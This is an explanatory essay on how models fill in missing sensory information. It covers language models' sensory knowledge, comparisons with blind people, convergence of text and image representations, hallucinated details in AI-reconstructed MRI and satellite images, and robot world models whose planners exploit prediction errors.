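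The question test is also a weaker measure of sensory knowledge than its name suggests. Many of the visual questions require spatial reasoning, such as working out which way the opening of a 7 faces after a rotation, and captioned photographs teach little about that. Models did better on colour. After further training on the team's text questions, GPT-4o mini rose from 57% to 100% on comparisons between colours, such as red and burgundy. The human volunteers scored 66% on those, so the model may partly have learned the question writers' conventions. On the three spatial topics, the model still averaged 67%, compared with 91% for people.

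The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the best overall model score, 69% against 86% for people, is weak evidence of how current systems would perform. The small effect of images may not hold for current systems either, particularly those trained on text and images together from the start.

### Knowledge that models have but don't use

More recent models show a different weakness. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) repeated psychology experiments in which people list whatever a word brings to mind. It used abstract nouns, which have no single object that anyone can see or touch. "Art", for instance, might bring to mind a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or the related word "creativity".

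The team tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model listed four properties for each of 293 nouns, and repeated this ten times. Another model then sorted the properties into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social matters, and word associations. The team compared the resulting profile for each noun with the human profile. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with 236 abstract words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91.

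The models listed more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. They listed about as many sensory and motor properties as people did, but often for different words. Larger models were no closer to people, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

The same models did much better when the question named the feature. The team asked them to rate how strongly they associated each of 751 nouns with 14 features, including colour, touch, taste and smell, and the person's own movement. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against a ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. In some of Google's open Gemma models, the team found internal features that tracked categories such as the senses and social matters. Strengthening one made a model list more properties in that category.

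The models therefore had much of the knowledge, but they didn't use it as people do unless prompted to. The Othello networks in the previous section may have had a similar problem using what they encoded about the board.

The 0.37 is a poor measure of sensory knowledge because the nouns were abstract, the team did not limit its selection to text-only models, and the main shortfall was in emotions and internal states, which a camera doesn't capture directly. The human ceilings are also correlations between group averages, so a single person's list would match the average less closely.

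### People blind from birth

People blind from birth, like language models, learn about colour without seeing it. They have never had visual experience, unlike people who lose their sight later, some of whom then hallucinate. The comparison is imperfect because blind people can touch, hear and move through the world, and they hear far less language in a lifetime than a model processes in training.

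Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, gave 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers a task much like that of the Lancaster Norms. Twelve of the blind participants were blind from birth, and the other five lost their sight by age five. Like Xu and colleagues, the team asked how much "people" experience each thing through a given sense, because they expected blind participants to answer zero if asked about their own vision. On a scale from 0 to 5, the blind group rated vision 4.09 on average and the sighted group 4.36, a difference that could be due to chance. The blind group rated touch higher than the sighted group did, at 3.35 against 2.74.

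GPT-3.5's lack of sight therefore can't by itself explain why it did so poorly on sensory ratings. People who have never seen, or saw only in early childhood, can learn how much others rely on sight. They probably learn much of this from conversation, perhaps with help from touch.

Blind people also know particular visual facts. Speed and colleagues review evidence that blind children start using colour words at about the same age as sighted children, and that blind adults know orange is more like yellow than green. Blind and sighted people differ more in finer judgements. In a 2019 study by Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny, both groups agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. The blind participants also found it very hard to sort animals by colour.

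*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (Mamus, Speed and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2019 study found that blind people rely more on an animal's place in the family tree when they reason about its appearance. This is a sensible prior, because someone who knows that an animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers and a beak. It helps less with colour, which can vary a lot between closely related species.

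Speed and colleagues describe an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting these foods into groups. A person can know that bananas and lemons are both yellow without grouping them by colour. This resembles the behaviour of the models that could rate a feature on request but didn't mention it unprompted, although those models were tested on abstract nouns rather than foods.

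Mamus and colleagues looked for such differences in gestures as well as words. They gave 30 people who were blind from birth or early life and 30 sighted people six seconds to convey each word without speaking. The blind group was less likely to produce a gesture for animals and for large objects such as bridges, but not for things people handle, such as spoons. Blind participants also traced outlines in the air less often. When both groups listed features in words, they shared much of their knowledge and differed mostly in fine detail, particularly for animals. The differences were largest where touch could not make up for sight, since people can learn the shape of a spoon by touch but not the shape of a bridge. A model trained only on text lacks touch as well as sight.

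### Do text and image networks converge?

Small networks of different designs arrived at the same internal geometry when they learned from the same stream of symbols. Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much bolder claim in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as networks grow and learn from more data, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether the data is text, images or sound. The name comes from Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms. If the hypothesis is right, the choice of training channel may matter less as networks grow, and some advocates of text-only training have taken it as support for their approach.

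To test the hypothesis, researchers need a way to compare networks whose internal numbers have no common meaning. Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest neighbours. They took a set of pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model, and found the k items that each network placed closest to a given item. The score is the fraction of neighbours in common, averaged over all items:

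score = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

Suppose k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, is 3 and the item is a captioned photo of a green banana. The vision network's nearest neighbours for the photo are a yellow banana, a plantain and a cucumber. The language model's nearest neighbours for the caption are a yellow banana, a plantain and a mango. Two of the three match, so this item scores 0.67. The original study used 1,024 picture–caption pairs from Wikipedia and k = 10. More capable language models tended to agree more with vision networks.

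Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that network size distorts many such comparisons. Some similarity measures give wider networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match, and more layers mean more chances of a close match by luck.

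To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above the level found with shuffled captions. On a common measure of overall layout, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. It stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by mutual nearest neighbours. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall layout. They see this as refining the original hypothesis rather than refuting it.

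Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned in *Back into Plato's Cave* whether neighbours among 1,024 items reveal much detail. The ten nearest items are about 1% of such a small collection, and some are near only because nothing closer is available. As the team added pictures and captions, up to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from about 1.4 shared neighbours in ten to less than 0.1. The lower score is still far above chance, but pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in similarly large collections.

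Text and image networks agree less in a larger collection because closer matches are available to each, and those matches differ. For a car, a vision network's closest match may be another car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues defined the neighbourhood as the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement remained stable as the collection grew. Text and image networks therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

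Short captions leave out most of a picture, which could explain the disagreement. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words, with agreement still below that between two vision networks. Newer language models with better scores on reasoning tests matched vision networks less closely than the trend in the original study predicted, although the trend partly continued on some tests of language prediction.

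In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that Gröger's team had mixed up two differences between its tests. The team's neighbour test was local and ignored exact distances, while its tests of overall layout used distances or similar quantities. You's team therefore built a test of overall layout that ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total length, known as a minimum spanning tree, then counts the links that the vision and language trees share. On this test too, vision and language models agreed more than chance, and more capable models generally agreed more.

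Agreement weakened when shared links or neighbours also had to be at similar distances. Under a moderate requirement, the score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for the tree. Under a stricter one, it fell to about 6% for both. Some drop was inevitable because the requirement can only lower the score, so the better evidence is that the advantage of larger models also shrank as the requirement became stricter.

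You et al. make a good case that convergence extends beyond close neighbours. However, they used the same 1,024 pairs as the original study, so their results don't answer the objection that agreement breaks down in finer detail. A text network and an image network may both place bananas nearer to mangoes than to cars, yet differ in which of a million banana photos they place nearest to a given one. Blind people's size judgements show a loosely similar pattern, with agreement about elephants and cows but not about bears and cows.

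### Telling a model that it is colour-blind

A text prompt can also describe a sensory limit that the model doesn't have. Designers sometimes ask a vision-language model to answer as a person with low vision or colour blindness, instead of testing with real people. The model is playing a role the user asked for, so its answer isn't confabulation. But a designer who treats the answer as a test result is mistaken, because it only predicts what such a person would report.

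Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, compared telling a model about a limit with imposing that limit. In one experiment, 14 models named the objects in photographs that were either blurred or clear but accompanied by a statement that the model's eyesight was poor. At the strongest blur, people could only guess. Models told that their eyesight was equally poor still named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly, though they reported less confidence. Blurring the photos lowered every model's accuracy, and in seven models the loss was as large as in people.

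The leading models could predict the effects of blur. When Chen asked three of them to estimate how well people would do at each level of eyesight, they predicted between 80% and 98% of the human loss. In several open models, the description left the object just as easy to read from the network's internal activity, and the models continued to use that information.

The colour-blindness test, published in October 2026, used an eye-clinic task called the Farnsworth D-15, in which a person arranges 15 coloured caps in order of hue. People with normal colour vision produce a smooth circle. Colour-blind people confuse certain hues, so their order jumps across the circle, and the direction of the jumps depends on whether they are red-blind, green-blind or blue-blind. Each model sorted 20 random layouts for each type. A layout counted as correct if the jumps matched the named type, so the maximum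 score was 60.

| Method | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal colours, no role | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Told that it is colour-blind | 37 | 44 | 13 |

Gemini and Claude both scored 20 out of 20 when told that they were green-blind, and 15 and 17 when told that they were blue-blind. When told that they were red-blind, they scored only 2 and 7, because they usually gave the green-blind order. This looks like an incomplete memory of a textbook, perhaps one that gives green-blindness more space. GPT-6 Sol mostly sorted the caps as a person with normal vision would, though it would have scored 20 by giving the green-blind order every time.

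A simple rule that sorts the caps along the one direction of colour still visible in each type of colour blindness gives the full textbook answer, scoring 60 out of 60. The reference patterns came from group results for 39 colour-blind people, only four of them blue-blind, so the test can't show whether a model would match any particular person.

Chen then changed the caps to the colours that each type of colour-blind person would see, and told the models nothing about colour blindness. The models scored between 54 and 59. With the original caps, a model had to ignore visible colour differences and remember which mistakes a colour-blind person would make. The altered caps removed those differences, so a model could make the same mistakes by sorting the caps normally.

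## Images reconstructed from too few measurements

A scanner's measurements, like Chen's altered colour caps, have lost some differences before any software processes them. For scanners, mathematicians can work out exactly which differences are lost and how large the resulting error can be.

Each measurement by a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner is a weighted sum over a whole slice of the body, which gives the strength of one striped pattern in the image. With as many measurements as pixels, a computer can calculate the image directly. But measuring takes time, and the patient has to lie still throughout. Fast MRI therefore skips many of the measurements and uses software to estimate the image from the rest.

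The standard way to write the problem is

y = f(x) + e

where x is the true image, f is the forward model (the rule that turns an image into measurements), e is noise, and y is what the scanner records. Working back from y to x is an inverse problem. The same equation describes CT scans, microscopes and satellite photographs. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, which *SIAM Review* published in 2025, give a typical MRI example. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns, and a scan that takes a quarter of the usual measurements collects 16,384 numbers. That leaves 49,152 independent ways to change the image without changing any measurement.

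### Two pixels and one measurement

If an image has only two pixels, left and right, and the scanner measures only their sum, a reading of 10 could come from (5, 5), (9, 1) or any other pair that adds up to 10. The pairs (5, 5) and (9, 1) differ by (4, −4), which adds up to zero, so adding it to an image doesn't change the reading. The changes that such a scanner can't detect make up its null space, or kernel. Here the null space consists of every pair (t, −t).

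Given only that two pixels sum to 10, a network trained on images with a bright left side returns (9, 1). Checking this answer against the measurement can't show whether it is right, because any pair that sums to 10 would pass. If the true image is (5, 5), the extra brightness on the left came from the training data.

The feasible set is the set of all realistic images that could have produced a given reading, allowing for noise. Suppose an image has two pixels, each with a value from 0 to 10, and the reading is their sum. Suppose also that the distance between two images is the difference between their left pixels. After a reading of 10, the left pixel could be anything from 0 to 10, so the feasible set has a diameter of 10. After a reading of 4, the left pixel could only be from 0 to 4, so the diameter is 4. If noise can shift that reading by up to 1, the true sum could be as high as 5,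 and the diameter grows to 5. With no reading at all, every realistic image is feasible. A vision-language model is in this position when it is asked about a scan it hasn't been given.

The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter for any possible reading, which is 10 in the noise-free example. No method that returns a single image can guarantee an error below half that size. Both (0, 10) and (10, 0) produce a reading of 10, so any single image returned for that reading is off by at least 5 for one of them.

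Whether the network reconstructs the correct image depends as much on which images are realistic as on the scanner. If every patient's left side were nine times as bright as the right side, only (9, 1) would fit a reading of 10, and the network would always be correct. Suppose instead that 90% of patients with this reading have the image (9, 1) and 10% have (5, 5). The table compares three possible answers and adds a type of patient absent from the training data.

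| Answer | Error if truth is (9, 1) | Error if truth is (5, 5) | Error if truth is (0, 10) | Average squared error over the 90% and 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (9, 1) | 0 | 4 | 9 | 1.60 |
| (5, 5) | 4 | 0 | 5 | 14.40 |
| (8.6, 1.4) | 0.4 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 1.44 |

The last answer is the average over the patients. A network trained to minimise squared error would return it, although it matches no patient. The answer (5, 5) has the smallest worst-case error but by far the highest average error. Training usually rewards low average error, so it favours answers that fit most patients but are wrong for unusual ones.

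### How a detail moves from one image to another

The network that returns (9, 1) for a (5, 5) patient makes this mistake because it is accurate on (9, 1) patients. Gottschling and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear forward models, in which every measurement is a weighted sum of pixels. Write A for the forward model, Ψ for the reconstruction method, x for an image and d for a detail, such as a small lesion. The theorem has three assumptions. The detail leaves almost no trace in the measurements, so that ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ for some small δ. The method reconstructs the image with the detail, x + d, to within δ. And the method is stable, meaning that a change in the measurements changes the output by at most L times as much. Then, for any noise e no larger than δ,

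‖Ψ(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ

The method adds the detail to an image that doesn't have it. The measurements of the two images differ by at most δ, and noise adds at most another δ. Because the method is stable, its outputs for the two differ by at most 2Lδ, and its error on the image with the detail adds at most another δ. With L = 2 and δ = 0.01, the output lies within 0.05 of the image with the false detail, so a false bright spot of size 4 would appear almost in full.

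Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a brain image from a simulated scan that took 20% of the full set of measurements. They had added a thumb to the image, which left a clear trace in the measurements, and a Mickey Mouse, which they had designed to lie in the null space. When they removed both shapes and repeated the scan, the reconstruction no longer showed the thumb but still showed the Mickey Mouse. The same mechanism could add a lesion to a scan, and it can also erase one.

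A second theorem concerns whole training sets. Suppose that a stable method has a small error on every image in a finite set, and that some detail changes the measurements by a small enough amount. Then infinitely many collections contain this set and have the property that the method adds the detail, or a variant such as its negative, to every image outside the original set. The original set can include both training and test images, so good test scores don't rule this out. However, the theorem proves only that such collections exist, and doesn't establish whether a hospital's future patients form one. The team also proved that a method designed with knowledge of the collection can avoid the error.

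A method might instead try to get both images right, with and without the detail. This is impossible if their measurements are identical. If the measurements differ slightly, it is possible, but the method has to be unstable. Suppose that two images are a distance of 4 apart, their measurements differ by 0.1, and a continuous method reconstructs each to within 0.1. Its two outputs then differ by at least 4 − 0.2 = 3.8, so it magnifies a small change in the measurements at least 38 times. In general, if η bounds both the errors and the difference in measurements, the magnification is at least

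(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

A small amount of noise can then make the detail appear or disappear. Gottschling and colleagues proved that random noise has some chance of doing this, but their theorem doesn't give the probability for a general noise distribution. In one of their tests, ordinary random noise caused the network DeepMRI-net to remove a feature from an image.

The team illustrated the trade-off with three networks that reconstructed images from about 17% of the measurements. The network trained on noise-free measurements was the most accurate but the least stable, and the reverse was true of the one trained on very noisy measurements.

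Older methods often rely on an explicit assumption instead of a training set, for example that a few simple patterns make up most of the image. According to Gottschling and colleagues, these methods typically avoid detail transfer if the assumption is correct and the measurements suit it. Two very different images that satisfy the assumption then can't produce the same measurements, so the feasible set is small. A prior is therefore risky if it rules out images that are rare but possible, rather than only those that can't occur.

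### Limits on the size of an invented detail

The transfer theorem gives sufficient conditions for a method to invent a detail. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. The forward model no longer has to be linear, only continuous, and the noise must be smaller than a known level ε. They also assume that the method's output is realistic and that the method is consistent, meaning its output would reproduce the measurements to within the noise.

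A consistent method can invent only details that are nearly invisible to the scanner:

‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2ε

The recorded measurements lie within ε of what the true image would produce and within ε of what the reconstruction would produce.

The full conditions follow from the fact that the same list of measurements can come from either image, with different noise:

f(x) + e = f(x + d) + e′

The method receives only the list, so it must treat the two cases alike. For a given range of noise, it invents the detail on x exactly when it would reconstruct x + d accurately from the same lists. "Accurately" means that the error is at most η, where η is no more than half the size of the detail, and that the reconstruction is perfect for at least one value of the noise. Researchers can therefore look for hallucinations without knowing the true image. They can take a plausible image with a detail,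 check that the method reconstructs it well, and check whether a realistic image without the detail fits the same measurements.

If a method is consistent and realistic, the feasible set contains both the true image and the method's output, so an invented detail can't be larger than that set's diameter. For such a method, no invented detail can exceed the worst-case kernel size, whatever the reading.

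The error also has a lower bound when a method is too stable or too concentrated. Take a reading whose feasible set has diameter D, and any size η below D/2. Suppose again that every output is realistic. The method is too stable if its outputs all stay within η of one reconstruction however the noise varies. It is too concentrated if it is consistent and all its reconstructions for that reading lie within η of one another. In either case, for at least one image in the feasible set, the method invents a detail and has an error of at least η.

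Many networks meet the second condition because they return one image per scan, and a single image has a spread of zero. The theorem therefore applies to any such network whose outputs are realistic and consistent. Even the cautious answer (5, 5) is off by 5 when the truth is (0, 10). The theorem guarantees that some possible patient would get a false detail, but it doesn't give a frequency, and such a patient may be very rare.

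Training on noisier data doesn't remove the problem, because it tends to make a method more stable, and too much stability is one of the theorem's two conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that returns a blurred average that isn't a realistic image, or a widely spread set of images. Shrinking the feasible set itself requires changing the problem, usually by taking more or better measurements.

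### Tests on digits, brains and buildings

Iagaru and colleagues first tested the theory on handwritten digits. They reduced images of 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12 and trained networks to restore them, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits left out of training. With noise, the networks produced some wrong digits, more often at the higher noise level. One network turned a 4 into a 9. When the team then gave it 50 noisy, low-resolution copies of that false 9, it returned a 9 each time, as the theorem requires. The gap in the training data caused errors only when the input was also noisy. Narrow training data and narrow input at run time can therefore do more harm together than either does alone.

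The MRI test used more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection, and a standard network called a U-Net. The simulated scans were eight times faster than normal. The team took a feature from one scan, removed the part of it that the scanner would detect, and blended the rest into another scan. The edited scan therefore had almost the same measurements as the original. In four examples, they added blood vessels, removed blood vessels, replaced a central ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) and added a cyst. All four edited images looked realistic, but the network's reconstructions lacked the edits, so the cyst would also have been missing from the reconstruction if a patient had really had it.

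By contrast, the scanner could detect much of a larger abnormality, labelled as a mass, so removing the detectable part changed its appearance considerably. A consistent method therefore couldn't invent the original mass from a scan of a patient without one. The risk of inventing a feature depends on how much of it lies in the null space, which researchers can calculate.

This evidence relies on edited images. The team searched the collection for two real scans whose measurements were so similar that noise alone could explain the difference, and found none. Such pairs may be rare, or the collection may just be too small to contain them. The team also judged by eye whether the edited scans looked realistic.

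To measure the errors, the team replaced the central ventricle in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs that passed quality checks. For each pair, half the difference between the two images is the smallest worst-case error possible for any single answer. The network's error was usually larger than this but of the same order of magnitude, and its output typically matched neither ventricle.

The team used satellite images to test a model on unedited data. The Sentinel-2 satellite photographs the Earth with pixels 10 metres wide, and the model sharpens these to 2.5 metres, turning each measured pixel into 16. The team cut 179 pairs of images into more than 160,000 small patches and found some that differed in detail but looked nearly the same at low resolution. On these, the model's worst-case error was close to the theoretical minimum because it produced images near the middle of the feasible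 set, which meant losing sharp detail.

The researchers also edited some satellite scenes. They could change the apparent condition of buildings while barely changing the low-resolution image, so no software could tell from that image alone whether the buildings were intact. But when they tried to remove a group of houses without changing the measurements, the houses only became blurred. A method consistent with the measurements would have to show something similar in that spot.

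### Accelerated scans in hospitals

Iagaru and colleagues cite a patient study by Hakim and colleagues of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning method for reconstructing MRI scans. The accelerated images had good or fair quality in 94.5% of cases, and 95.7% of sequences (the separate series of images that make up an examination) had quality at least as good as in the standard scan. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter. In two patients, the new artefacts could have been mistaken for disease in the temporal lobes, but other images from the same examinations showed no lesions there.

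Iagaru and colleagues cite this as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare, but the 84.8% figure only partly supports that claim. An artefact is any feature that comes from the imaging process instead of the body, and many, such as streaks or bands, look nothing like anatomy. The share of sequences with a convincing false detail could be much lower. The study is better evidence that high overall quality scores can hide local faults, since the same scans had both high scores and new artefacts.

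Several clinical studies support the objection that priors usually improve images. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025) found no significant difference in artefacts between deep-learning and conventional scans, and no clear case in which the faster method hid disease. *Deep learning MRI halves time while preserving quality*, a trade-press article, reports a time saving of 51.6%, but notes that the people who rated the images often disagreed. In *Deep learning-based acceleration and denoising of 0.55T MRI* (2025), images from a weak-magnet scanner had fewer artefacts after deep-learning processing. In *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* (2026), deep learning reduced the pixel width from 0.4 to 0.2 millimetres while cutting the examination from 10 minutes 14 seconds to 9 minutes 30 seconds.

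These benefits are real and consistent with the theory, since a prior that is right for 90% of patients improves most images. But ratings of image quality are a poor test for hallucinations, because a convincing false detail or a missing cyst doesn't make an image look worse. Smaller pixels also don't prove that the scanner measured finer detail. The finding that no disease was clearly hidden is more relevant, though how much it shows depends on how many patients had the kind of small lesion that a fast scan can miss.

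Some staff at the hospital in the 2025 study prefer to combine conventional and deep-learning sequences. This makes sense because a second sequence with different measurements can rule out images that fit the first. In the two-pixel example, measuring the left pixel separately would leave only one image that fits both measurements.

Whether a filled-in detail counts as a hallucination also depends on what the image is for. Iagaru and colleagues note that a feature without strict support in the data may ruin a precise measurement and still be useful for diagnosis. In *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use*, Haller and Hedderich (2025) warn that slight changes in contrast could bias studies that compare brain volumes with those from older scans. Such a change might not matter to a doctor looking for a tumour. Averaging the error over a whole image can also hide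 a false detail. A false cyst of 10 × 10 pixels occupies only about 0.1% of a 320 × 320 image, so it would barely change the average. Iagaru and colleagues therefore measured errors only in the region where the detail appeared. No error measure catches an invented detail that happens to be correct, but the detail is still confabulation if the software presents it as measured.

### Sampling many reconstructions

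Software can show this uncertainty by producing many reconstructions instead of one. Diffusion models are well suited to this. They learn to remove noise from images, and generate a new image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. If the software also adjusts the image at each step to match the measurements more closely, the final image fits the scan. A different random start gives a different image. The usual uncertainty map shows how much each pixel varies across these images.

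An ideal sampler for the patients above would return (9, 1) in 90% of runs and (5, 5) in the other 10%. Variation between the images would then indicate that the measurements do not fully determine the image. But a detail may appear in every image either because the measurements require it or because the prior strongly favours it. A sampler trained only on bright-left images might return (9, 1), (8.9, 1.1) and (9.1, 0.9). The measurement allows any value from 0 to 10 for the left pixel, but the uncertainty map would show little uncertainty there because the training data was narrow.

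Even an ideal sampler can miss a possibility if it produces too few images. A detail with a 5% probability will be missing from all 11 independent samples 57% of the time. A sampler that is ideal for one hospital is also wrong for another where half the patients have (5, 5), just as the banana camera's prior was wrong in the second shop. Real samplers sometimes produce unrealistic images too, so the variation among their samples can be a misleading guide to the risk of error.

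Iagaru and colleagues saw a related problem in the satellite tests. They treated an edited scene as the truth and generated 11 reconstructions from its low-resolution version. The reconstructions could contain different details, none of which matched the scene, so a varied set may not include the truth. The researchers suggest that experts also test particular details by hand, using the pasting method from the MRI experiment. For example, a radiologist could check whether a cyst at a certain spot would have changed the measurements.

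Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, looked at how unsupported details enter a diffusion model's output in the first place. At each step, the direction in which the image should change is the sum of two parts:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The first part moves the image towards what is typical in the training data, and the second moves it towards agreement with the measurements. In the two-pixel example with simple random noise, the second part can push the sum towards 10, but only the first part, the prior, can move brightness from one pixel to the other. Practical methods apply the measurement correction through the network's estimate of the finished image, so the two parts are less cleanly separated, but Jin and colleagues still identify the prior step as a place where hallucinated content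 can enter.

The method, Robust Prior Update, changes only that step and keeps the same rule for the measurement correction. It first moves the image slightly against the prior's push, then recalculates the push from the new position and applies it to the original image. This is meant to make the change more conservative and less dependent on the exact starting point.

The team tested this on 1,000 photographs of faces, with either a blur or a missing square that covered about a quarter of the picture. The new method's results were closer to the originals than a standard diffusion method's in all three face tasks. When restoring one blurred photograph, the standard method added part of a pair of glasses. For the missing squares, human judges who could see the original preferred the new method in 91.1% of comparisons, excluding ties. The input contained no direct measurement of the hidden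 part of the face, so this preference doesn't mean that the method recovered it. The method also doesn't estimate how uncertain each detail is. On ImageNet, a more varied collection of photographs, the blur was much milder and many comparisons ended in ties, perhaps because the measurements left less for the prior to fill in.

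## Robots that predict the future without touch or with too little experience

The software in the previous section fills in a picture of the present. Some robots use a network to predict what they will sense next, given what they have sensed so far and a movement they might make. The network can make a convincing but wrong prediction when the robot lacks a sense the task needs, such as touch, or has the right senses but too little experience of the situation. The first problem calls for new hardware and the second for more practice.

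### Planning with predicted futures

An action-conditioned world model, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines it, gives the probability

p(next observation | history, action)

where the history contains what the robot has observed and done so far. A model that leaves out the action can only average over the behaviour in its training data. If people in the training videos nearly always lifted the cup they were holding, it will predict that the cup rises whatever the robot plans to do.

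To look further ahead, the robot feeds the predicted observation back into the model with the next action, and repeats. Researchers call this chain of predictions a rollout. Errors can build up, as they did for the simulated planets. If each step had a 2% chance of introducing a serious error, and errors never went away, about 60% of rollouts would be free of serious errors after 25 steps.

A robot can plan by predicting the results of many action sequences and choosing the one that should end closest to its goal. There are too many possible sequences to try, so researchers often use the cross-entropy method, which narrows a random search in rounds. Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues (2026), in *Visuo-Tactile World Models*, started each search with 36 random sequences, each covering two seconds of movement. Their software predicted how each sequence would end, compared the predictions with a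 picture of the goal, and kept the best five. It then drew new sequences similar to those five. After ten rounds, the robot carried out the best sequence found.

Such a search selects for the model's mistakes as well as for good plans. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate plans would work, and the model rates all 10 as good. It also correctly rejects 98% of the other 990, which leaves about 20 bad plans that look good. About two-thirds of the plans that look good will fail, just as common yellow bananas produced many false "green" readings. If the model scores some bad plans slightly better than the good ones, a longer search is more likely to end on a bad plan.

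Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this in simulation by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of search. On a task that required moving through a door between two rooms, the success rate of a published model called DINO-WM on 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, although the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. After 60 rounds, it was 28%. The team tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%.

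The model's predictions were little help in identifying plans that would fail. Tian and colleagues tried several scores that might separate failing plans from good ones, and rated each by its AUROC. This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores based on the model's predictions reached only 0.46 to 0.63. This makes sense because the search had already selected plans that the model predicted would succeed.

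Checking each plan against its own prediction worked better. The team trained a small network to estimate the movement between two consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalised any plan whose actual movements didn't match the estimates. On the door task, this raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%. Some recorded positions in that task's training data also disagreed with the video frames, and the bad plans relied on these errors.

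Researchers call the general problem model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that a learned model is uncertain where data is scarce, and that a robot planning inside the model can't correct the resulting mistakes by trial and error. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains how a planner ends up where data is scarce. World models usually learn from recordings of experts, but a planner chooses actions only for their predicted result, even if no expert would do anything similar. One remedy is to carry out the planner's action sequences and train the model on what happens.

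More frequent observations can also help, though sometimes only a little. In one test in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that saw only the first observation and predicted five steps ahead succeeded in 23% of episodes. Replanning from a new observation after every step raised this to 30%. Predicting 30 steps ahead without new observations did slightly better, at 36%. The frequent observations kept the starting point of each plan accurate, but five-step predictions were too short to show whether the robot was heading towards a distant goal.

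### What touch adds to a camera

Higuera and colleagues studied a robot arm whose hand has a touch sensor in each of four fingertips. A small camera inside each sensor films a soft surface as it deforms against an object, while a separate camera films the whole scene. The team describes two identical video frames of the hand around a cup. The cup will rise with the hand if the fingers are gripping it, but will stay on the table if they aren't quite touching it. The scene camera's image fits both outcomes, so both belong to what the previous section called the feasible set, and only touch can rule one out.

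A vision-only model that returns a single future has to rely on its prior. Suppose that the fingers had a firm grip in 80% of the training examples with this view. Higuera and colleagues trained their models to minimise absolute error. When there are two possible outcomes, the single prediction that minimises this error is the more common outcome, so an ideal vision-only model would show the cup rising every time and be wrong in the other 20% of cases. Squared error would favour a blend of the two futures, as it did with the two-pixel images, which is at least easier to recognise as wrong. In practice the models received 1.5 seconds of video, which might show the fingers closing, so many cases would be less ambiguous than this one.

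The team trained one model on video alone and another on video and touch. Both learned from the same 124 demonstrations of eight tasks, recorded while a person controlled the robot remotely. The team then gave both models the actions from recordings not used in training, and compared the predicted videos with the real ones by tracking points on the objects.

One measure, object permanence, tested whether an object's predicted path stayed correct even while the hand hid it. Another, causal compliance, tested whether objects stayed still in the predictions when nothing pushed them. For both, the error was the distance between the real and predicted paths, scaled for comparison.

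| Task | Object permanence: error with touch | Causal compliance: error with touch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placing fruit | lower | 43.6% lower |
| Pushing fruit | lower | 16.4% lower |
| Stacking cubes | lower | slightly lower, not significant |
| Wiping with a cloth | lower, not significant | 66.1% lower |
| Scribbling with a marker | lower, not significant | higher, not significant |
| Average | 33% lower | 29% lower |

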